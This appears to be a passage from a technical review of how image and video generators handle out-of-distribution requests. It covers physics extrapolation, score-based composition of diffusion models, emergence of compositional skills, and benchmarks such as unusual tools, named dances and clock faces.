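The number of clips rose with the number of templates, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the experiment doesn't fully separate variety from quantity. But the model trained on 6 templates handled familiar combinations about as well as the others. It evidently had enough clips to learn those scenes but lacked examples of other combinations. All the large models trained for the same number of steps, so the model with 6 templates trained on each clip ten times as often as the model with 6 million clips.

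The 6 templates together included every pair of the eight types, so training on every pair interacting was not enough to make scenes with four of them work reliably. After training on the same 60 templates, the smaller model produced implausible clips more than twice as often as the larger one. With only 30 templates, the larger model still did slightly better than the smaller one with 60. That last comparison is uncertain because it rests on 100 test clips for each model, but the fall from 67% to 10% is too large to be due to chance.

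Even in the best model's videos, a grey ball vanished, and a rigid bar broke when a ball touched it and then became whole again. Viewers can spot these errors, but they would probably miss a ball that moved slightly too fast. The 10% figure therefore reflects a looser standard than the velocity errors in the simpler scenarios.

In smaller tests, the models combined events as well as objects. One model was trained on clips of a blue square moving past a stationary red ball, and on other clips of the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. It then correctly generated scenes in which both moved. Another model joined a collision and a bounce into one sequence. But when the bounce clips in its training set did not include the red ball, the ball sometimes disappeared after the collision. Kang and colleagues think the model was imitating those clips.

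### Could words or clearer pictures help?

Most commercial generators learn from captions, but these models received no text. To test whether text would help, Kang and colleagues added a written description of the starting state to the input of the 89.5-million-parameter model in the collision scenario. In another version, they added the starting values as numbers. Neither addition improved predictions within the training range. Beyond it, the numbers increased the error slightly and the text increased it much more, perhaps because the model had learned to rely on particular words and values from training. The test used only descriptions of two balls, so it doesn't show whether the much broader knowledge a generator could gain from captions of real videos would help.

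Some details cannot be determined from the picture. In some clips, a ball is almost exactly as wide as the gap below it, and a difference of one pixel decides whether it falls through. The model may generate a believable clip with the wrong outcome. This ambiguity limits what any model can learn from pixels, but it cannot explain the failure in uniform motion, because the opening frames show the speed clearly enough for nearly perfect predictions within the training range.

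### Repeating the experiment

*Learning How the World Evolves* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic test with the same simulator and the smallest type of model, but measured the error in the ball's position instead of its velocity. In uniform motion, this error rose from 0.081 within the training range to 0.705 beyond it. The same model also did worse beyond the range in falls, collisions, repeated bounces and scenes in which the ball grew or shrank.

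*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) cites Kang and colleagues and *SemanticMoments* (Huberman, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that larger video models still fail to extrapolate basic mechanics. But *SemanticMoments* presents a method for finding videos with similar motion, so citing it here looks like a mistake and adds no independent evidence.

Li, Liu and colleagues then built a model that does extrapolate. It reduces each frame to a set of coordinates that describe where things are and how large they are. From the first three frames it calculates how fast the coordinates are changing and how fast that change is itself changing, which correspond to velocity and acceleration. The network predicts only the change in acceleration, and fixed arithmetic produces the next position:

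new acceleration = old acceleration + network output
new velocity = old velocity + new acceleration
new position = old position + new velocity

For uniform motion, this model's position error rose only from 0.044 within the training range to 0.046 beyond it. After training only on red balls moving left to right, it also correctly predicted the motion of a blue square moving right to left.

Much of this success comes from the design. When a ball rolls at a constant speed or falls under constant gravity, its acceleration does not change, so the correct network output is zero and the fixed arithmetic gives the right answer at any speed. Bounces and collisions test learning better because the network has to supply the sudden change. Errors rose more in these cases, from 0.057 to 0.075 for bounces and from 0.051 to 0.078 for collisions, but stayed well below those of the ordinary video model.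 The experiment shows that the opening frames contain enough information to extrapolate, and that the ordinary model fails because it lacks a suitable structure.

Other systems with physics built in show a similar pattern. *Programmatic Video Prediction Using Large Language Models* presents a method that predicts video by writing a program. Given a single example of uniform motion, the method had a velocity error of 0.019 both within and beyond the training range. Its error on collisions was 0.48 even within the range, so a program extrapolates well only if it describes the right process. *LaWM* (2026) applies built-in mechanics to real videos. At launch speeds outside its training range, its position error was 0.438, compared with 0.758 for a conventional predictor.

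### Starting from a pretrained generator

The models may have failed because they were trained only on clips of a few coloured shapes, whereas a generator's training on real videos includes objects moving at many speeds. Kang and colleagues tested this by further training Stable Video Diffusion, a pretrained open model, on uniform motion. Its error was 0.051 within the training range and 0.908 beyond it. But it was less accurate within the range than their own models, so it had not adapted well to the simple clips, and the result is weak evidence about pretraining in general.

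Two later studies used more realistic scenes. In *PISA Experiments* (2025), Li, Michel and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained generator Open-Sora, which means they trained it further on a smaller, more specific set of videos, in this case simulated clips of everyday objects falling to the ground. About 5,000 clips were enough for it to outperform every other generator they tested, including Sora. A version without the pretraining did worse than the fine-tuned Open-Sora. But when objects fell from new heights or at new distances from the camera, the average error in the time of impact rose from 0.09 to 0.19 seconds. Even a fall from 2.5 metres, the greatest height in the test, takes only 0.71 seconds.

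Part of that error may come from the input. Open-Sora was given only one opening image, and a small object near the camera can look the same as a large one far away, although the two take different times to reach the ground. In *What about gravity in video generation?*, Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reduced this ambiguity by giving the same generator four opening frames, and fine-tuned it on 50,000 simulated falls, throws and slides. Its velocity error still rose from 0.279 to 0.423 when heights, speeds and slopes went beyond the training range. Further training with physics-based rewards lowered the out-of-range error to 0.382.

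The best evidence that video models do not always fail beyond their training range comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned six pretrained video generators on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The pendulum's effective length ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 metres in training, and the tests included lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A longer pendulum swings more slowly, so the researchers could infer a length from the motion in each generated clip. A model that imitated the nearest training example would make the 1.76-metre pendulum swing as if it were 1.51 metres long.

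Three of the models, Wan, HunyuanVideo and Helios, avoided this: in every test, the length implied by the motion was outside the training range, on the correct side. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14 to 17% away from the tested lengths.

Li, Wang and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the same clips. These fitted ordinary cases about twice as accurately as Wan, but their implied lengths went beyond the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When a scene contained three hanging objects, both models merged them into a single object in the centre, which was the layout of every training clip. These results agree with Kang and colleagues' findings and suggest that pretraining helped Wan go beyond the training range.

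There are two reasons for caution. First, a pendulum's period depends on the square root of its length, so the new lengths took the period only 7 or 8% beyond the training range, whereas Kang and colleagues tested balls up to 50% faster than any in training. Second, the pretrained models may have seen swinging objects of many lengths before fine-tuning. In that case, the test lengths were outside the fine-tuning data but within the range covered by the models' training as a whole.

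The same experiment shows that a model can fail even when it has learned the relevant motion. HunyuanVideo left a lamp hanging motionless when given only an image of it tilted at 60 degrees. When given two seconds of correct motion ending in the same position, it made the lamp swing, and the period lengthened for wider swings as it should. One image shows a position but no velocity, so the model may have inferred the wrong starting state. This does not explain the failures with rolling balls, because the three opening frames in those tests showed the velocity.

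Pretrained generators also don't always fall back on the nearest familiar value. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested three open generators without fine-tuning them. In one test, they asked CogVideoX to show a thrown object under different strengths of gravity, and measured the gravity from the curve of the object's path. If the model imitated the nearest familiar case, the measured gravity would follow the request up to the edge of the familiar range and then stay there. If it reverted to the familiar, the measured gravity would return to a single default, such as gravity on Earth.

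The results fitted neither pattern. In two of the three generators, the random starting noise largely determined the physical value, and the request had almost no effect. With the same noise, CogVideoX produced nearly the same gravity for every request between 5 and 15 metres per second squared, and changing the noise changed that value. The scenes were simple drawings unlike most real footage, and many clips from one generator contained no measurable motion. The CogVideoX test described gravity in words, whereas Kang and colleagues showed the speed in the opening frames, so the models may have failed at different stages.

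## When can a model combine things it has only seen apart?

A request can be out-of-distribution even when each of its parts appeared in the training data. For example, if every furnished room in the training data had a couch or a coffee table but not both, a room with both is a new combination. Models can learn to handle new combinations to some extent. In Kang and colleagues' falling-object scenes, the share of implausible clips fell from 67% to 10% as training covered more combinations.

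A user can ask for both objects in one prompt, or the model can make a separate prediction for each object and the sampler can combine these predictions while it removes the noise. Combining predictions is easier to analyse because a formula gives the distribution it should produce.

### Adding and subtracting scores

Let p₀ be the distribution of photographs of plain rooms, p₁ that of rooms with a couch and p₂ that of rooms with a table. The composed distribution is

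p*(x) = (1/Z) · p₁(x) · p₂(x) / p₀(x)

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying p₁ by p₂ favours images that are probable under both, but it counts the walls, floor and light twice. Dividing by p₀ removes the extra count. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, so the scores combine as

∇ log p*(x) = ∇ log p₁(x) + ∇ log p₂(x) − ∇ log p₀(x)

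A model that can generate all three kinds of room already estimates the three scores on the right, so this method needs no further training.

*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors that can make the result worse. Sampling error, which the paper calls inference-time approximation error, can occur even when all three scores are exact. Score estimation error occurs because a trained network's scores are only approximate. The distance between the generated distribution and the target is at most the sum of these two errors.

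Sampling error arises because the formula holds for clean images, but a diffusion model works with noisy ones, and composing noisy distributions is not the same as adding noise to the composed distribution. For example, bell curves centred on zero can be composed by adding the inverse variances of p₁ and p₂ and subtracting that of p₀. If p₁ has variance 10, p₂ has variance 1 and p₀ has variance 1.1, the target's inverse variance is 1/10 + 1 − 1/1.1 = 0.19, which gives a variance of 5.24. Adding noise of variance 1 should raise this to 6.24. But composing the three noisy curves, whose variances are 11, 2 and 2.1, gives 8.72, so the distribution the sampler uses is too wide. Soiffer and colleagues prove that a deterministic version of the sampler ends with a variance of 10 × 1 / 1.1 = 9.09 instead of 5.24.

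The mismatch disappears if p₀ has variance 1. Then p₂ and p₀ cancel at every noise level, and composing the noisy curves gives 11, the correct 10 + 1.

### When each object has its own part of the picture

This cancellation is a simple case of a condition defined by Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*. Distributions are factorised conditionals if the pixels divide into separate regions M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, and each object affects only its own region. For the couch, this means

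p₁(x) = p₁(x inside M₁) · p₀(x outside M₁)

The regions must also be independent of each other in the plain room. A couch picture is then equivalent to a plain room with a couch pasted into M₁. Adding and subtracting the scores leaves the couch score in M₁, the table score in M₂ and the plain-room score everywhere else. Bradley and colleagues prove that ordinary denoising with exact scores then produces the right distribution. The result can contain two objects even if no picture in the source distributions does.

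One test of the idea used CLEVR, a set of simulated scenes with simple solid objects, and composed up to nine locations. When each source distribution had one object at a fixed location and the base was an empty scene, composition worked for several objects but got worse as more were added. Real scenes meet the condition only approximately, because objects cast shadows and hide each other.

Composition also depends on the base distribution. When the source distributions stayed the same but the base was scenes with one object at a random location, composition failed and often produced no objects. This is probably because a scene with one object at a given location also has every other location empty. Composing nine locations then pushes each one towards having an object once and towards being empty eight times. The method worked again when the scenes could also contain up to four other objects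 at random locations, because an object in one location then gave little information about the others. With these scenes of up to five objects, the method could place more than five, but large numbers of objects led to visible errors.

In many combinations, the attributes do not occupy separate regions of the image. An oil-painting style, for example, affects every pixel. Bradley and colleagues show that the formula still gives the right distribution if the attributes are separate in some internal set of features, but ordinary denoising may then fail to sample from it. In their tests, yellow objects composed correctly with blue, cyan and magenta ones but not with red, green, brown or grey ones. Yellow differs from the grey background mainly in the blue colour channel, where blue, cyan and magenta match the background. With SDXL, an open text-to-image model, "photo of a dog" composed well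 with "photo, with red hat" but not with "photo of a horse", because the dog and the horse would each be the main subject.

Composition can also help when a single prompt fails. In *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem*, Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models on images of two handwritten digits side by side, then generated 300 images for each of eight pairs left out of training. When the diffusion model received both digits as one input, 323 of the 2,400 images were wrong. Adding separate predictions for the left and right digits reduced this to 171. For a flow-matching model, errors fell from 158 to 99. The digits occupy separate halves of the image, so the condition nearly holds. For the diffusion model, using separate predictions in only the first 15% of the steps raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, which fits with the early steps setting the layout.

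### When the target lies outside the training data

Bradley and colleagues' proof assumes exact scores. To see what happens with learned ones, Soiffer and colleagues used points in a plane instead of pictures. One condition has covariance diag(10, 1), which means a variance of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the other has diag(1, 10). The base determines where the target lies:

- With base covariance I (variance 1 in both directions), the inverse variance of the target is 1/10 + 1 − 1 = 1/10 in each direction, so the target is 10I. About 12% of its points are more than 3 units from zero in both directions, compared with fewer than one in a thousand under either condition. The target therefore reaches beyond the training support, and Soiffer and colleagues class this case as out-of-distribution.
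- With base covariance 10I, the inverse variance is 1/10 + 1 − 1/10 = 1, so the target is I. The training data cover this region well.

Both cases meet the condition for factorised conditionals, so they have no sampling error, but the same mistake in a learned score distorts the result far more with base I than with base 10I. At height y, the vertical scores of the two conditions are −y and −y/10. Base I has score −y, so the composed score is −y − y/10 + y = −y/10. If the network overestimates the first condition's score by 10%, the composed score becomes −y/5, twice as strong as it should be. With base 10I, the same mistake changes the composed score only from −y to −1.1y. Base I is more sensitive because two large terms cancel and leave a small result, so a small error in either term is large relative to that result. The network also tends to make larger errors where it had little training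 data.

### Why a correction can make things worse

Skreta and colleagues introduced Feynman–Kac correction in 2025 to remove sampling error. It runs several candidates through denoising at once and gives each a weight. At every step it copies candidates with high weights and drops those with low ones. For the compositions considered here, the weights depend on

‖s₁‖² + ‖s₂‖² − ‖s₀‖² − ‖s₁ + s₂ − s₀‖²

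where s₁, s₂ and s₀ are the three scores. Soiffer and colleagues prove that this quantity is always zero for factorised conditionals with exact scores, so the correction does nothing. In the vertical direction with base I, for example, the terms are y² + y²/100 − y² − y²/100 = 0.

If the network overestimates the first score by 10%, the terms no longer cancel, leaving 0.18y². The correction then selects candidates by height, even though nothing needs correcting. With more candidates, it can select more strongly for the network's mistakes.

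The table shows the distance between the generated points and the target, averaged over 30 runs. A distance of zero would be a perfect match, but even exact scores don't reach zero because each comparison uses a finite sample. The learned scores come from models trained on 10,000 points. "One candidate" means no correction, and "outside" marks targets that extend beyond the training support.

| Base and target | Scores | One candidate | 16 candidates | 256 candidates |
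|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10I, target I (inside) | Learned | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.078 |
| Base 10I, target I (inside) | Exact | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Base 20I, target 0.95I (inside) | Learned | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| Base 20I, target 0.95I (inside) | Exact | 0.066 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| Base I, target 10I (outside) | Learned | 0.395 | 1.970 | 2.821 |
| Base I, target 10I (outside) | Exact | 0.112 | 0.113 | 0.114 |
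| Base 1.1I, target 5.24I (outside) | Learned | 0.852 | 2.012 | 2.832 |
| Base 1.1I, target 5.24I (outside) | Exact | 0.638 | 0.098 | 0.082 |

With bases 20I and 1.1I, the distributions are not factorised and there is sampling error. The correction removes most of this error when the scores are exact. With learned scores, it still helps when the target is inside the training support, but the distance more than triples when the target extends beyond that support. For base I, the distance with 256 candidates is 2.82, compared with 3.16 for a generator that puts every point at the centre.

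Most of the catastrophic failure in this example comes from the correction. Without it, the failure is much milder than the paper's title suggests. The target 10I is about 3.2 times as wide as the target I, so the same relative error gives a distance 3.2 times as large. Adjusting for width reduces the learned model's distance for 10I from 0.395 to about 0.125, compared with 0.075 for I.

The correction can also help outside the training data. In another test, where each distribution had several clusters and the sampling error was large, using 16 candidates reduced the learned model's distance from 3.96 to 2.17, but with 256 candidates it rose to 2.67. Soiffer and colleagues also trained a separate model for each condition, as someone combining existing generators would have to do. For base I, this nearly doubled the uncorrected distance, from 0.395 to 0.764. They suggest that sharing one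 network among the conditions keeps its errors more consistent.

### A couch with a painting, and a couch with a table

In a test with images, Soiffer and colleagues generated photographs of rooms with FLUX.1-schnell, an open image generator, and trained a new diffusion model on them. They paired a couch with either a framed painting or a coffee table. The couch and painting are close to factorised because one stands on the floor and the other hangs on the wall, but the coffee table also stands on the floor, so the couch's position limits where it can go.

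In the in-distribution version, the base was an equal mix of empty rooms, rooms with either object alone and rooms with both. About half of the pictures for each condition showed both objects. The model usually combined a couch and a painting correctly, though it sometimes left one out. It often failed to produce both a couch and a table, and many of its pictures were distorted. With 16 candidates, the correction made both objects appear for either pair.

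In the out-of-distribution version, only about 1.7% of the pictures in each distribution showed both objects. The couch or the painting now often appeared without the other, and the correction distorted the pictures further without adding the missing object. The couch and table never appeared together, and those pictures were severely distorted.

The missing objects, however, are weaker evidence than they seem. Soiffer and colleagues state that nearly all of this target consists of rooms with both objects, but by their own proportions, such rooms make up less than 1% of it. In the couch condition, 95% of the pictures show a couch alone, compared with 1.7% in both the other condition and the base. The formula therefore gives couch-only rooms a weight of 0.95 × 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.95, and rooms with only the other object get the same weight. Rooms with both get 0.017 × 0.017 / 0.017 = 0.017.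 Even a perfect sampler would mostly show single objects. The distortion is still a failure, although the paper illustrates it with sample pictures and does not score it.

Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in some settings no method applied only during generation can sample efficiently from such targets. They haven't proved this, and their measurements come from points in a plane. They also limit the claim to "vanilla" models, their term for models trained with standard objectives and without features designed for composition. The CLEVR scenes and digit pairs show that composing learned scores can work for new combinations when the parts barely interact. A picture with six objects is new as a whole, but most small regions of it resemble parts of the training pictures, so a network that relies mainly on nearby pixels may still estimate the score well there.

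### How a single model learns new combinations

Most users write one prompt and rely on the model to combine its parts. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied how this ability develops, using pictures of objects that varied in shape, colour and size. The model trained on large red circles and on three kinds of object that each differed from them in one attribute. It learned these combinations first. At around the 20th pass through the data, it learned new combinations that differed from a training combination in one attribute. At around the 40th, it learned to draw small blue triangles, which differed from the closest training combination in two.

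The last step looked sudden because a picture counts as correct only if every attribute is right, so steady improvement on each attribute can look like a jump in the share of correct pictures. If the model gets each of three attributes right 80% of the time, independently of the others, 51% of its pictures are correct. At 95% each, 86% are correct.

Okawa and colleagues trained a model on data in which the only small objects were blue triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on missing combinations either failed to correct the mistake or overwrote what the model had already learned.

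Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. Early in training, the models produced images that resembled one of the training classes. Later, they began to combine small size with blue. A model stopped early would therefore produce something like its training images when asked for a combination it could have learned. The models learned an attribute sooner when it changed the pixels more, for example when the two colours differed more strongly.

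The model could combine the concepts before ordinary prompts could make it do so. After about 6,000 training steps, exaggerating the colour values in the input or changing the network's internal activations reliably produced small blue circles. With normal input, some runs succeeded only after about 8,000 steps and others never did. A model trained on photographs of faces still couldn't generate women with hats from a plain request after 2 million steps, but changing its activations produced them. So a failed request doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

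*Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) shows mathematically that, in simple networks, the error on new combinations can fall, rise and fall again during training, and confirms this in text-conditioned diffusion models. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) finds that models learn rules for small parts before rules for the whole. With limited data, their output is consistent only over short distances, and these distances grow with more data or training.

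### Varied data and complete labels

In the falling-object experiment, the variety of combinations and the number of training examples rose together. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) varied them independently, using simple drawn shapes, in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* Models trained on many combinations with few examples of each did better on new combinations than models trained on few combinations with many examples of each.

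When one requested value, such as the size, was outside the training range, the model usually still got the other attributes right. Position was the exception, since an unfamiliar position could also spoil the size, rotation or shape.

Whether a model can combine things also depends on how completely its training images are labelled. Park and colleagues hid the word "red" in some of the labels for red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle. As they hid the word more often, the triangle turned from blue to purple and then to red. They compare this with a text-to-image model that drew a red strawberry when asked for a yellow one. Captions rarely mention that a strawberry is red, so little in the training data teaches the model to separate the colour from the fruit. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, found a similar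 effect when they left each attribute out of a training picture's label with a probability of 10%. The model then failed on some new combinations, even though the test requests specified every attribute.

The type of model also mattered in Farid and colleagues' experiments. A diffusion transformer could draw an unsmiling man with blond hair after training on other combinations of sex, hair colour and smile. MaskGIT, which builds a picture by choosing codes from a fixed list, produced a badly distorted face. To find the cause, they tested models that shared some features with each. Most of the diffusion transformer's advantage came from predicting continuous values instead of codes, whether or not the model used diffusion. Adding a second training task with continuous targets to MaskGIT made up part of the difference.

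### Building composition into the model

*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a change in design can help. Models were trained on CLEVR scenes with a few objects, then asked to place more objects at specified locations. Some models received the locations as a grid that marked every object, some as a grid that marked only one, and some as a list of coordinates. The table gives the largest number of objects each model could place, meaning that it succeeded at least some of the time for every number up to that one.

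| Location input and design | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid marking one object | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of every location | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid marking one object, local design | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of every location, local design | not tested | 9 | not tested |

In the successful model with the ordinary architecture, the score at each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and nearby requested locations. The models that failed also responded to distant locations, or barely responded to the requested ones. Bradley then changed the architecture to force the score to be local. With the same training data and input, the model that had generated two objects now generated nine. This is strong evidence that locality caused the improvement, because the intervention changed little else. The result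 also shows that a model trained from scratch on one to three objects can generate well over three.

A text prompt seldom links words to places so clearly. In SDXL, Bradley found that each word of a prompt had nearly the same influence all over the image. The model rarely succeeded when a prompt asked for three different animals, each in its own position. Inside the network, however, concepts of different kinds, such as animals and art styles, were somewhat more separate than concepts of the same kind. This may help SDXL combine a subject with a style, but the measurements don't show that the separation is why it succeeds.

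Other proposals try to find or create such a separation. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) breaks a prompt into increasingly detailed descriptions and gives the model the general ones while the noise is heavy and the detailed ones later. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single unfamiliar example. It searches a trained model's scores for familiar patterns that fit parts of the example, then combines these patterns by multiplying their densities.

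Soiffer and colleagues recommend changes to training or architecture but did not test them. These include object-centric models, which represent each object separately; causal models, which represent how one part of a scene affects another; and latent diffusion. Results from Sethi and colleagues give some reason to doubt that latent diffusion would help. Beyond the training range, their model drew circles of the right size in 51.5% of cases when it worked on pixels, but in only 7.1% when it worked in a latent space. Dividing the latent image into four times as many pieces raised this to 36.1%, so much of the gap may come from how coarsely the model divides the image. These tests used new sizes, not new combinations, so they are only indirect evidence about the proposal.

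## How do current models handle rare objects, actions and requests?

The experiments on new combinations mostly used small models and simple scenes. Commercial generators have trained on so much more material that it may include someone turning a screw with a coin or driving in a nail with a book. *TAILOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested four image models and four video models on everyday tasks with usual and unusual tools.

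### Books as hammers, sponges as knives

The TailOR benchmark appeared in June 2026 and has 80 tasks, such as hammering a nail. Each task comes with one regular tool, two unusual tools that should work and two that cannot. A heavy book, for example, is hard enough to drive in a nail, but a sponge is too soft to cut a carrot. GPT-5 proposed tasks and tools for 18 kinds of action, and human reviewers removed or corrected the unsuitable ones.

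Half of the prompts ask for the result of using a tool, such as the book on the nail, without saying whether it works. The other half state the outcome, which for an impossible tool is a failed attempt. There are 1,600 prompts in total, with separate ones for images and videos.

Human annotators and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can examine images and video, answered the same questions about the outputs. Interaction accuracy covers whether the object ends up in the right state, whether the tool acts on it sensibly and, in videos, whether the motion is plausible. The table gives the human scores in percent, both with the outcome withheld and with it stated.

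| Model | Regular, withheld | Regular, stated | Unusual, withheld | Unusual, stated | Impossible, withheld | Impossible, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 (image) | 78 | 76 | 55 | 60 | 51 | 55 |
| GPT-Image-1 (image) | 75 | 79 | 52 | 57 | 48 | 52 |
| Qwen-Image (image) | 70 | 74 | 48 | 52 | 43 | 47 |
| Z-Image (image) | 50 | 51 | 27 | 30 | 28 | 25 |
| Veo 3.1 (video) | 80 | 79 | 47 | 45 | 42 | 44 |
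| Sora 2 (video) | 72 | 70 | 49 | 46 | 45 | 47 |
| Wan 2.2 (video) | 51 | 58 | 28 | 36 | 30 | 26 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 (video) | 47 | 56 | 34 | 29 | 20 | 27 |

All eight models scored lower with unusual tools than with regular ones. When the prompt didn't state the outcome, the drop was 13 to 33 percentage points. Gemini's scores were mostly lower than the human ones but fell in the same way. Its scores for Sora 2 went from 63% with regular tools to 40% with unusual tools and 36% with impossible ones.

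With impossible tools, typical failures include a sponge that cuts a carrot and a walnut that suddenly cracks under a soft object. With unusual tools, a book may bend against a nail or fail to move it. Even with regular tools, some videos show a hammer that touches the nail without a visible swing or hits it repeatedly without driving it in.

Li, Hong and colleagues conclude that the models rely on memorised scenes, such as a hammer with a nail, and do not reason about properties such as hardness. The carrot result fits this explanation, because pictures of cut carrots are common and the model replaced an unusual outcome with a familiar one. But memorisation cannot explain why a model would show a hammer failing to drive in a nail, since that scene is unfamiliar. The best score with a regular tool was only 80%, and three of the eight models scored about 50% when the prompt did not include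 the outcome.

Annotators also scored whether the requested objects were present, had the right properties and were in sensible positions. When the outcome was withheld, this score was an average of 21 points lower for unusual tools than for regular ones, and interaction accuracy was 23 points lower. Ratings of visual quality and physical realism each fell by about 0.6 points out of 5. The models therefore had trouble just drawing the unusual scene, which may explain part of what looks like poor physical reasoning.

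In 16 of the 24 comparisons in the table, human scores were higher when the prompt stated the outcome. This gives little support to the claim by Li, Hong and colleagues that models often did worse with the outcome stated because they fell back on familiar patterns. Still, every model did worse with an unusual tool and a stated outcome than with a regular tool, so working out the outcome was not the only difficulty.

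Many of the smaller differences in scores mean little. The human scores come from 1,080 outputs, or about 22 per figure in the table. For Sora 2 and Nano Banana 2, the four-point gap between unusual and impossible tools is smaller than the effect of one output changing from completely wrong to completely right. Some models also refused certain prompts, which the researchers replaced, so the models were not all tested on the same prompts.

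Li, Hong and colleagues assumed the unusual pairings are rare and did not count them in any training data. Using a coin to turn a screw, for example, may well be common in videos of household tricks. The researchers also asked GPT-5 for tools that "might work but are less ideal", so some of these tasks may be harder to depict for reasons other than rarity.

*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger benchmark with prompts that contradict the real world. Its 1,092 scenarios are based on school-level science and sociology, and each has three versions. The first follows a real law, the second changes the law and states what the picture should show, and the third changes the law but leaves the model to work out the result. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, Nano Banana Pro scored 0.93, 0.76 and 0.67 out of 1 on these versions. FLUX.2-dev, an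 open model, scored 0.83, 0.48 and 0.29. All 14 models scored highest on the first version and lowest on the third.

Lei, Pu and colleagues also gave ten open models pairs of concepts that rarely occur together, without changing any law. Scores fell only from 0.92–0.99 for common pairs to 0.80–0.90 for rare ones. In another test, they replaced the name of an object or attribute with a description, in case the name itself leads models to generate the usual picture. All ten models improved, but only by 0.09 for FLUX.2-dev and at most 0.06 for the others. Familiar associations therefore seem to explain some of the failures with changed laws, but probably not most.

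### Nine dances

The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) describes a test of named actions. The news organisations The Markup and CalMatters asked Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Kling 2.5 and Hailuo 2.3 for videos of nine dances, including the Macarena, the chicken dance, a TikTok dance called the Renegade, a folklórico dance from Jalisco and the bird dance of the Cahuilla people. The journalists submitted each prompt once to each model. They did this in late 2025, according to The Markup's companion story, *Our video tests prove generative AI still sucks at dancing* (2026).

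None of the 36 videos showed the requested dance, though 35 showed someone dancing. The other showed the lower half of a person doing side lunges. One reviewer judged the videos, with help from a second where necessary, and dancers who knew the cultural dances checked the videos of those dances.

Eleven videos also had faults such as sudden changes of clothing or limbs that dissolved and re-formed. These faults were rarer and milder than in the journalists' first tests in late 2024. One choreographer called Veo 3.1's video "staggeringly lifelike", although it did not show the movement in the prompt. *HumanScore*, a benchmark of thirteen video models, also reports a gap between how plausible human movement looks and how well it fits the mechanics of the body.

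When asked for a specific dance, the models apparently fell back on familiar, generic dancing. Rarity doesn't easily explain this, because videos of the Macarena and the chicken dance are plentiful. Captions may seldom name the dance, so a model could train on many examples without connecting them with the word. A model must also show the moves in the right order within a short clip, which is a stricter requirement than showing a single recognisable pose.

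Detailed step-by-step instructions did not make the videos more accurate. The journalists did not try starting images or models built specifically for human motion. In Cazzaniga's clock test, a drawn dial often worked when a text description had not, so the video models may have been capable of some of the movements they failed to produce from text prompts.

### Wine glasses and clocks

Some failures with still images became so well known that people now use them as standard tests. One test is to request a wine glass filled to the brim. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many AI models, includes this prompt in its *Media benchmarks* because almost every photograph of wine shows a glass about a third full. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has a public test called *Full Glass of Wine* that uses the same request.

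The evidence that newer models pass the wine glass test is mostly anecdotal. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Why Can't ChatGPT: Draw a Full Glass of Wine?*, one user wrote that the problem was with DALL·E and seemed to be gone in the company's next image model. In *Follow Up: Nano Banana 2 - Wine Glass Test*, another user asked for a "full glass of wine" and got one with a gap below the rim, as a restaurant might serve it. That is a reasonable reading of the prompt, so testing whether a model can produce something other than the usual picture requires more exact wording, such as "filled to the brim".

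Clocks provide better evidence because anyone can check the hands. In Cazzaniga's October 2026 test, Seedream 5 Pro and the two GPT 2.5 models drew all three clocks correctly in all 27 images when the prompt gave the times in digits. Two other current models, Flux.3 and Ideogram 4.5, did not get all three right in any of their 27 images. The scoring was fairly lenient, allowing the minute hand to be five minutes off. With about half that tolerance, the share of fully correct images from the 20 current models fell from 34% to 19%.

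A model could default strongly to 10:10 and still draw other times correctly. Seedream 5 Pro set 70 of 81 dials to 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, but passed when the prompt gave one. Ideogram 4.5 set only 8 of 81 dials to 10:10, but failed when the prompt gave a time. Across the 20 current models, 309 of 540 dials were wrong when the prompt gave the time in digits. Of these, 136 showed 10:10, so fewer than half of the errors were reversions to the default. Most of the others had swapped, overlapping or otherwise misplaced hands.

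A model's success on a famous example is hard to interpret because the model may have been trained on similar pictures. The press had covered the 10:10 default by January 2025, and Cazzaniga cites a July 2025 blog post about fine-tuning Stable Diffusion to generate full wine glasses. Other developers could have trained on such pictures too, and online discussion of a failure adds examples that later training sets may include. A full wine glass is no longer out-of-distribution for a model trained on enough of these examples. Success would then show that the developers had filled one gap in the data, but not that the model copes better with other gaps.

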